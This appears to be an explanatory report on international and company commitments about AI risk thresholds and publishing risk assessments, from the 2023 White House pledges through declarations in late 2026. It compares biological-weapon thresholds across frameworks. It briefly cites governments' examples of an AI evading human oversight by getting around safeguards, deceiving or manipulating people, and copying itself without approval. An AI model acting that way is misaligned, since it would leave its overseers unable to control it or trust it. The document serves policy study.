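# International commitments on AI risk thresholds and the publication of risk assessments before release

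## The pledges, their signatories and their basic terms

International commitments on AI risk thresholds are promises to decide in advance how dangerous an AI model may become before its developer must act. Governments and the companies that build the most capable models have made them since 2023, usually together with promises to test models for dangerous abilities and publish the findings. The main argument for them is that a developer can examine a model before anyone else has it, while a dangerous ability is hard to take back once the model is on sale or its files are free to download. Almost all of these promises are voluntary, though the European Union, California and New York have since written rules that make parts of them mandatory.

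### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary in the pledges describes what a company does when its staff worry that a model it has trained could be dangerous, for example that a model unusually capable in biology might help someone make a biological weapon.

The biology model is a *frontier model* if it is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The pledges define this level differently. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (the Seoul Commitments), cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The quotation is from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies' earlier pledge, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is narrower. Its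 promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which it illustrates with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the biology model merely equals its best rival, only the Seoul Commitments cover it. "Current" is also ambiguous. It could mean July 2023, which would bring nearly every leading model since then into scope, or the day of release, which would include only models that surpass all existing ones.

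A *severe risk* is a risk of very large harm. The usual examples are AI help with a biological weapon, major cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. The Seoul Commitments contain the phrase but do not define it. Ministers who met in Seoul a day later named two sources of severe risk: a model's ability to help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and its ability or tendency to evade human oversight. Their statement is part of the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

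A *threshold* is a level, set in advance, at which a model's risk or capability requires a stated response. A *capability threshold* describes what a model can do, such as guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through work that would otherwise need a specialist. A *risk threshold* gives the likelihood and size of a harm, such as the model adding more than one in ten thousand to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. (Both examples are invented.) Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about but much harder to measure, so capability often serves as a stand-in. The Seoul Commitments permit either kind and also let companies include safeguards or the context of use in the definition, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

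Under the Seoul wording, a severe risk is intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company whose model crosses the threshold can still add *safeguards*, or mitigations. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users, limit who gets access, and protect the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring.

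A company's *safety framework* covers its models in general and sets out the thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision process. A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, covers one model. In it the company reports the model's safeguards and the results of its *pre-release evaluation*, the testing done before outsiders could use it. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside body that runs some of those tests or checks the company's claims. *Internal deployment* is the company's own use of the model, which may begin months before any release.

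### Who joined which pledge

The table lists company pledges and government texts together, because later promises lean on earlier ones.

| Date | Pledge | Who joined | Notable absentees | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more companies in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | xAI; Chinese companies | Voluntary, until regulation on substantially the same issues takes effect |
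| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Russia; no company is a party | Non-binding political declaration |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Apple | Voluntary |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China | Non-binding political statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | About 60 countries, including France, India and China, and the EU | US, UK | Non-binding political statement |
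| February 2026 | New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China | None of the leading AI powers | Non-binding political declaration |
| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon and Microsoft; companies outside the US | Voluntary; "morally binding" |
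| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration | See the next section | See the next section | See the next section |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others | The announcement has no list of signatories | Voluntary |

China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers said they planned to identify shared thresholds. A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, joined the Seoul Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which announced the pledge, highlighted Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The other fourteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung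 Electronics and xAI.

The list of signatories grew quietly from 16 to 20, apparently between September 2024 and March 2025. The copy that AGORA collected on 22 September 2024 has only the original 16 names. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had four more: the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the chipmaker Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese company not on the list, has signed a separate Chinese industry pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, which resembles the Seoul text.

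The Joint Commitment followed a meeting between President Trump and company heads. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Although the commitment is described as "morally binding", CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) calls it a set of voluntary standards, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a path toward self-regulation. The administration has since set deadlines. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, companies are to have safety teams and outside evaluation partnerships by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse describes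 the deadlines as binding but says the consequences of missing one are unknown.

It is doubtful whether the Dumfries House Principles have signatories. King Charles III convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, developed the text with them in confidential talks. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants who contributed, and states that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. As Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes, the principles carry no penalties and no body checks compliance. Anyone who wants to hold a company to the principles would first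 need to confirm that the company itself has endorsed them.

### The eight paragraphs of the Seoul Commitments

The Seoul text is the fullest of the company pledges on thresholds. It opens with a promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs follow. In them the companies promise to:

- **I.** Assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
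- **II.** Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model comes.
- **III.** Explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
- **IV.** Set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all.
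- **V.** Keep investing in their ability to do all of the above, and take account of emerging science and standards.
- **VI.** Adhere to paragraphs I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources.
- **VII.** Be publicly transparent about how they carry out I to VI, subject to exceptions, and share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
- **VIII.** Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

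Paragraph IV has the strongest language, but it leaves the judgement with the company. A developer goes ahead only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below a threshold it has set itself. Paragraph II provides for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. The preamble also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, so loosening the biology company's threshold next year would not in itself break the Seoul Commitments, provided that the company published the change and its reasons.

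### Three promises that are easy to confuse

A company can promise to publish a safety framework, to follow it, and to publish an assessment of each model, and it can keep one of these promises while breaking another. Suppose the biology company has published a framework on its website. If it releases the model past its own threshold with no safeguards, it has failed to follow the framework. If it tests the model, adds every safeguard in the framework and then releases the model without publishing the results, it has followed the framework but has not published an assessment.

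The promise to publish a framework, made in the preamble of the Seoul Commitments, is the easiest to check. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies and nothing from six. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are debatable cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but neither document is clearly a framework "focused on severe risks", which is what the companies had promised. The White House commitments of 2023 contain no such promise and do not mention thresholds. The closest equivalent is a commitment to disclose red-teaming (deliberately attacking one's own system to find its faults) and other safety procedures in public reports.

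The promise to follow the framework is based on paragraphs IV and VI of the Seoul commitments. Strictly, paragraph VI commits a company to paragraphs I to V, not to everything in its own framework. This matters when a framework goes further than the Seoul commitments. If a company promised in its framework to have outsiders test every model, and then skipped the outside tests once, it would have broken its own policy. Under the Seoul commitments, it only has to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain what part outsiders play, if any.

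The White House document, the oldest text, has the clearest promise to publish an assessment of each model. In commitment 6, companies undertake to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities so far as disclosure is responsible, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment. The Seoul companies affirmed a shorter, general commitment to report capabilities and limitations publicly, which omits the clause about every significant release. Paragraph VII may be read as filling the gap, since transparency about how a company carries out paragraph I ought to include what its risk assessments found. But a company could argue that a general account of its methods is enough, and it could withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk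 or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

Neither text sets a publication date. Under the White House document, companies test their products before releasing them to the public and publish the results, but a system card published a month after launch would still satisfy commitment 6 as written. Commitment 6 also covers only public releases, so if a company's staff used a model for six months before its release, the company would not have to publish a report during that time.

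The other pledges add little on these three points. At Bletchley, governments encouraged developers to be transparent about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but did not get any company to promise to publish anything. The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds of its own. The four items in the Joint Commitment for which the White House has set deadlines concern teams, evaluators, controls and committees, not publication.

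The New Delhi declaration contains no risk threshold and no promise to publish a risk assessment. At the same summit, companies separately pledged to share aggregate data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. This information is useful, but it does not show whether a model can help with a weapon.

None of the ten headings of the Dumfries House Principles mentions risk thresholds or the publication of risk assessments either. The closest are "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Each heading has practical implications beneath it. Those that Thesis9 recounts concern a right of appeal to a human being in the most consequential decisions, the protection of children and vulnerable adults from manipulation, and the siting of data centres. The biology company could endorse all ten headings without having a threshold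 for biological weapons or a system card.

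## What governments have agreed about shared thresholds

Governments have agreed to look for thresholds together but have not agreed on one. They came closest in Seoul on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their pledge. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to identify the levels at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit statement includes no thresholds, and neither do the main declarations governments have signed since then.

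### The threshold passage in the Seoul statement

In paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers acknowledge a role in identifying risk thresholds, together with companies, civil society, academics and the international community. These thresholds are levels at which the risks of a frontier model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". In the closing paragraphs, the ministers plan to identify them "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

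The threshold in the Seoul Commitments differs from the ministers' threshold. The companies promised to say when a severe risk becomes intolerable and what they would do then. The ministers were looking for the point at which a risk becomes severe, which is presumably lower, and they attached no response to it. A government that found that a biology model exceeded the ministers' threshold would not have to notify anyone, order more tests or delay the release.

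The ministers also listed what an assessment of a model's risks "may include":

- what the model can and cannot do (its capabilities and limitations)
- what it tends to do (its propensities), for example whether it deceives its users
- the safeguards in place, including how well they stand up to deliberate attacks and manipulation
- foreseeable uses and misuses
- where and how people will use it, including any larger system it becomes part of
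- its reach, which presumably means how many people it affects
- other relevant risk factors

Every item is optional, and the ministers did not rank them. Two governments could apply the whole list to the biology model and still disagree, because one gives the most weight to what the model can do and the other is reassured that only a few hundred vetted laboratories have access.

The list is also hard to combine with the threshold because it includes safeguards among the criteria for assessing risk, while the threshold concerns the risk *without* them. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to test the model twice, first with the safeguards off to see whether it belongs in the severe class, and then with them on to see how much of the risk is left. The statement does not require this, so a company could report only the second result and say that it had considered the ministers' criteria.

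The ministers gave two examples of severe risk, help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight, but specified no likelihood or number of deaths for either. The weapons example applies only if a model can "meaningfully assist" non-state actors. Evasion includes getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and self-copying without explicit human approval. Neither example covers major cyberattacks or help for a state's own weapons programme.

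"Meaningfully" is the closest thing to a threshold in these examples, but it is undefined. The biology model might save a trained virologist a week of reading, or it might let a student do the same work. Most people would call the help to the student meaningful, but the help to the virologist is debatable, and governments would have to decide whether it counts in order to set a shared threshold.

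### What the UK press release added

In the Seoul statement, ministers acknowledge a role in identifying thresholds but never call them shared. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government press release that closed the summit, describes countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", so readers who know the agreement only from the news may think that governments promised more than they did.

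| Question | Ministerial statement | UK press release |
|---|---|---|
| What do governments undertake? | To work with others to identify thresholds | To develop thresholds |
| Must the thresholds be the same everywhere? | Left open | Yes, they are "shared" |
| What is due before the Paris summit? | Proposals, as an "ambition" | Proposals, as an "ambition" |
| What would show success? | Joint work and a set of proposals | Thresholds that the signatories hold in common |

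Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, put it even more strongly in the release, saying that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

Whether governments kept their word depends on which text they are judged by. They have failed by the standard of the press release, since no shared threshold exists, but under the statement a government could cite a few meetings with companies and academics and say it had done what it planned. The statement is the fairer test for the other 26 countries, because it is the text they agreed to. The UK can reasonably be held to its press release as well.

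### The missed deadline of February 2025

The deadline fell at the Paris summit, which had a much broader agenda. In the summit's statement, participants set out priorities for advancing the public interest and narrowing digital divides. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the statement as very short and lists access to AI first among its subjects.

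The UK and the United States, both behind the Seoul plan, did not sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. According to CSIS, a UK spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes US Vice President JD Vance telling delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

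None of the reported reasons concerned thresholds. The UK's complaint is consistent with its government wanting more on severe risks, but the spokesperson did not mention the proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready.

Governments stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration", so it would be too strong to say they broke a promise. They did not say who would consider the proposals or whether the public would see them, so officials may have exchanged drafts in private. But private drafts do not help a company that wants to know what the threshold is. Later declarations are clearer evidence of failure. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 contains no risk threshold, and the two main declarations of autumn 2026 contain neither a threshold nor any reference to proposals from the Seoul process.

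### Thresholds at the United Nations in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, in which leaders and ministers of 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, urge UN member states to explore creating an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

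This goes further than the Seoul statement in one respect, because governments would meet if a model crossed a threshold. If a common test showed that the biology model could assist with weapons, its home government could expect to be called to a meeting, but not to be ordered to stop the release. The signatories did not name a capability, a test or a level, and they asked states only to "explore" the institution that would need them.

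Most of the countries with the most influence over frontier models were missing from the Call for Control's signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported the next day that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions against treating a missing signature as opposition to the principle. That caution proved right for at least France, which seven weeks later hosted a declaration that cites the Call for Control as groundwork.

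On 23 September France convened a UN Security Council briefing that the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers came closest to discussing thresholds when they talked about measurement. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and for systems that let states verify commitments.

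Neither proposal would set a shared threshold. With a common test, every government would get the same score for the biology model, but each could still decide what score is too high.

The G7 also discussed AI in 2026, at Evian in France. The Paris Declaration describes the meeting as part of the groundwork for cooperation but does not link it to any threshold.

### The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026

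President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The result is called the Paris Call in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Paris Declaration in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The declaration does not use the word "threshold", but its first commitment is the one closest to the work left unfinished in Seoul. Policy makers, researchers and developers are to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks" and supported by common technical standards and evaluation methods. The framework would concentrate on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks (which the Seoul ministers omitted) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,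 and on the risks of growing autonomy and loss of control.

The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared public repository. It could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. If they carry this out, an outsider could compare the biology company's results with a rival's without working out whether the two had measured the same thing.

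The declaration sets no deadline for the format or the repository, and no organisation is responsible for running either. It also does not define "non-sensitive", so the biology company could classify its most worrying results as sensitive and publish the rest. Like the earlier company pledges, the declaration does not require publication before release.

Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They promise to have mechanisms for shutting down a model within their control, including during training and internal use, a period that most earlier pledges barely cover. But they do not say what would make them use these mechanisms. A company could build one for the biology model and keep its promise without ever deciding what result would justify a shutdown.

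All signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised. What this requires of a company varies by country, and it requires nothing where the authorities have adopted no standard.

#### Who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six endorsing governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. According to a note beside the names, the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, dated the next day, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which most likely joined later.

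Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains why. The company or the Élysée could confirm whether Sakana AI signed before anyone tries to hold it to the declaration. The Canadian list also has four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

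The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The Dutch government lists the text as a diplomatic statement, and it contains no penalty for signatories that ignore it.

#### The criticism that it lacks teeth

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the following day that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The article also notes that there are no shared risk limits. No signatory seems to have replied to CeSIA in public. The nearest thing to a defence is Macron's announcement that everyone had made commitments on independent and public evaluation, on sharing alerts after serious incidents, and on the responsibility of developers.

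The criticism is correct about thresholds. The declaration sets no limits, so a signatory can release any model without breaching one. A defender could answer that governments have to agree on how to measure a danger before they can agree on how much of it to accept, and that the common framework is a step towards this. That answer would be more convincing if the Paris signatories had set a deadline, but they did not, and the Seoul ministers missed theirs.

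### The case for and against common thresholds

The most widely supported argument for shared thresholds is that they would make risk assessments easier to compare. Suppose one company tests its biology model with the safeguards off and calls the result "moderate", while another tests with the safeguards on and calls its result "low". Nobody outside the companies could tell which model is more dangerous. The Paris signatories want evaluation results to be more comparable across countries, and Altman and Amodei made similar requests at the Security Council. Common tests alone would provide most of this benefit. A common threshold would also give the ratings a shared meaning, so that one company could not call a risk "low" when another would call it "unacceptable".

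A common threshold could also reduce the advantage of being less careful. At the Security Council, Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. If only one company followed this rule, it might hold the biology model back for three months and lose customers to a rival with a looser rule. A shared threshold would reduce that loss, but only if it covered the rival and someone checked the rival's results. The Paris Declaration would not meet either condition, even if it contained a threshold, because Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are outside it and no international body verifies compliance.

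The objection that measurement is immature appears in the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit, in which they acknowledged that the science of AI safety needed to advance and that some risks called for more data. In the same sentence, they recognised the need to turn what they already knew into proactive measures. If tests are unreliable, a fixed limit can reward bad testing. A company whose staff work hard to draw out the biology model's abilities may find that it has crossed the line, while a company that tries a few simple questions finds nothing. This is a strong argument against a precise figure, such as a yearly probability of an attack, but a weaker one against a plain description of a capability that governments agree to revise as tests improve.

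Other governments object to common rules on principle. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's representative at the Security Council wanted each state to decide its own controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Neither was speaking about thresholds in particular, but a threshold that obliges a government to act is hard to reconcile with either position. Governments can also differ for practical reasons. A country with few high-security laboratories might reasonably want a lower limit for biological risks than one that can contain an outbreak quickly.

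Rivalry between the United States and China may be the largest obstacle, since either country would see a limit that bound only itself as a handicap. The AI100 project at Stanford University published a report on the subject on 10 November 2026. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), which relies on the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, the project's researchers concluded that the declarations have neither legal nor normative force, that both powers treat AI as a contest they must win, and that rules will be possible only if the two cooperate.

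China's position is less clear than that of the US. At the UN Security Council, China called for shared global governance while the US rejected international controls, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). But China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement or the Paris Declaration, and was not among the signatories of the Call for Control at its launch.

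The US and China can still agree on small things. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, and Amodei suggested to the Council that governments begin with agreements every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be easier to agree on than a threshold because it forbids an action and doesn't require anyone to measure what a model can do. For the same reason, the biology company couldn't use it to judge whether its model is safe to release. The UK may make the next attempt at a broader agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the US and China.

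## How to write a threshold that can be checked

Paragraph II of the Seoul Commitments leaves each company to say when a severe risk becomes intolerable. The company has to give "specific examples of situations" in which a model would pose such a risk. According to the copy in AGORA, the thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined. Since governments have not agreed on a threshold, this requirement rules out very little.

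Outsiders should also be able to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the biology company promises not to release a model that gives "significant help" with a biological weapon, that wording is no easier to check than the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully assist". To make the promise checkable, the company would have to specify whom the model helps, what those people could have done without it, whether the safeguards are on during the test, and what result counts as crossing the threshold.

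### Four kinds of threshold

A company can draw the line in terms of computing power, capability, estimated risk or a benchmark score.

| Kind | What it measures | Cost of checking | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (compute) | Calculations used to train the model | Very low; the developer has the records | Only loosely related to danger |
| Capability | What the model can do or help someone do | High; often needs experts and trials with people | Vague wording; weak tests that miss an ability |
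| Estimated risk | Likelihood and size of harm | Very high; needs estimates of attackers and their intentions | Small changes in guesswork reverse the answer |
| Benchmark score | Performance on a fixed set of questions or tasks | Low once the test exists | The test may not measure the danger, or models may outgrow it |

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. The developer knows this figure before training starts and doesn't need to ask the model dangerous questions to get it.

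But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example of ordinary progress in which compute triples and training methods become three times as efficient. The effective increase is ninefold, but a compute limit would count only the threefold increase in compute. Developers also struggle to predict how a given increase will affect a model's capabilities. Anthropic's first framework mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin for further growth in scale. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of changes to the policy that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are too dangerous.

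Capability thresholds are the most common kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in nine of the twelve company frameworks it examined. Capability indicates danger more directly than compute does, but risk also depends on who has access to the model. A model that can guide a student through making a pathogen poses less risk on a locked computer in one laboratory than on a public website, yet a pure capability threshold applies equally to both.

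An estimated risk accounts for that difference because it includes who has access and how well the safeguards work. It also lets a company compare a biological danger with a cyber danger on one scale. Few companies have tried to put figures on risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) put a figure on the harm by singling out requests that risked more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It put no figure on the likelihood, which a risk threshold also needs, and required only that it be "foreseeable and non-trivial".

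Limits on benchmark scores are the easiest to check, but models can exceed them quickly. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave 15% as an example of a limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. By November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) listed 60% for Grok 4 and 61% for Grok 4.1 on the test's text questions, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* later reported 65.5%. These scores did not breach any limit, since xAI never adopted the 15% figure and measures this ability with the safeguards removed. But a company that had adopted such a limit for the model without safeguards would have had to stop releasing models or abandon the limit within the year.

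### How four companies describe the biological threshold

The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta say about biological weapons. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. OpenAI and Meta also have thresholds for help to experts, but the table includes only OpenAI's threshold for help to novices and the part of Meta's that covers lower-skilled people.

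| Company | Core of the threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" people make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | No baseline in the definition | significantly, basic, serious potential, catastrophic |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | functionally substitute, scarce, well-resourced |
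| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people to create known threats | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | meaningful, basic, relevant |
| Google DeepMind | "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | low to medium, severe |
| Meta | Skills "sufficient" for complex workflows, or the ability to "consistently execute" laboratory protocols | Small cells of low or moderate skill | No date; the model must "uniquely enable" the threat | sufficient, consistently, complex, uniquely |

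Anthropic's wording dates from July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was revising in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Google DeepMind and Meta wording comes from METR's December 2025 collection, so anyone applying it should first check for a newer version.

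The differences matter when a result is middling. Suppose, using invented figures, that science graduates with access to the biology model complete 30% of a set of laboratory tasks, while similar graduates without it complete 20%. Meta could reasonably say that people who fail 70% of the tasks do not "consistently execute" them. OpenAI would have to decide whether the extra ten points "enable" a novice to finish a weapon or only make failure a little less likely. Anthropic's staff could disagree at length about what "significantly" means. Google DeepMind might be the first to find its threshold crossed, because a small gain spread over many possible attackers can add a lot of expected harm, but it would need a figure for "severe scale" to know.

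Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the AI models of 2023. With a fixed date, a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's model is just as dangerous. Meta's word "uniquely" allows that argument, since a model that does only what other available models do arguably enables nothing uniquely. The argument for a moving baseline is that withholding such a model may protect nobody. That is a fair reason to release it, but the company should state it openly rather than build it into the measurement.

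OpenAI's comparison with 2021 leaves some doubt about the novice threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, criticises the threshold as unclear. The definition does not say how many novices must succeed, or how often. If one gifted student in fifty finishes the work with the model's help, the model has enabled a novice, but most novices still fail.

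#### Anthropic's change of wording

A company can make a threshold clearer and less strict in the same edit. Anthropic said it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

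The new version is more precise. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the weapons could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, and that to meet the threshold the model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. An outside biologist could at least argue about whether a model does that.

The new version also appears harder to reach. In August 2026, Anthropic stated that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, which sounds very close to the old threshold, but do not meet the revised one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the definition now covers only substitutes for scarce expertise and excludes other routes to a weapon. For instance, a model that doesn't match a leading specialist might still let a team of ordinary scientists try many more designs. Anthropic may be right that expertise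 is the main barrier today, but a threshold for novel weapons should allow for the possibility that the main barrier is something else.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the extra detail which test decides whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine this. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

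### A risk threshold worked through

A risk threshold avoids words such as "significant", but it needs numbers that are hard to find. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose the biology company decides that its model may add no more than 0.01 successful biological attacks a year, or one a century. It estimates that 200 people in the world have the skill to attempt such an attack with the model's help, and that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year. That makes two attempts a year. Without the model, 0.1% of attempts succeed. With it, 1% do. The calculation is:

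extra attacks a year = people × yearly chance of an attempt × increase in the success rate

This gives 200 × 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.018, or about one extra attack every 56 years, which is above the limit.

The company then adds safeguards that deny the model's help in 90% of attempts. Attackers who are denied help may still go ahead, but their chance of success falls back to 0.1%. This leaves a tenth of the added risk, or 0.0018 attacks a year, so the company could release the model under its own rule.

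| Situation | Extra attacks a year | Limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 capable people, no safeguards | 0.018 | Exceeded |
| 200 people, safeguards work in 90% of attempts | 0.0018 | Met |
| 2,000 people, safeguards work in 90% of attempts | 0.018 | Exceeded |
| 200 people, each with ten tries at getting past the safeguards | 0.012 | Exceeded |

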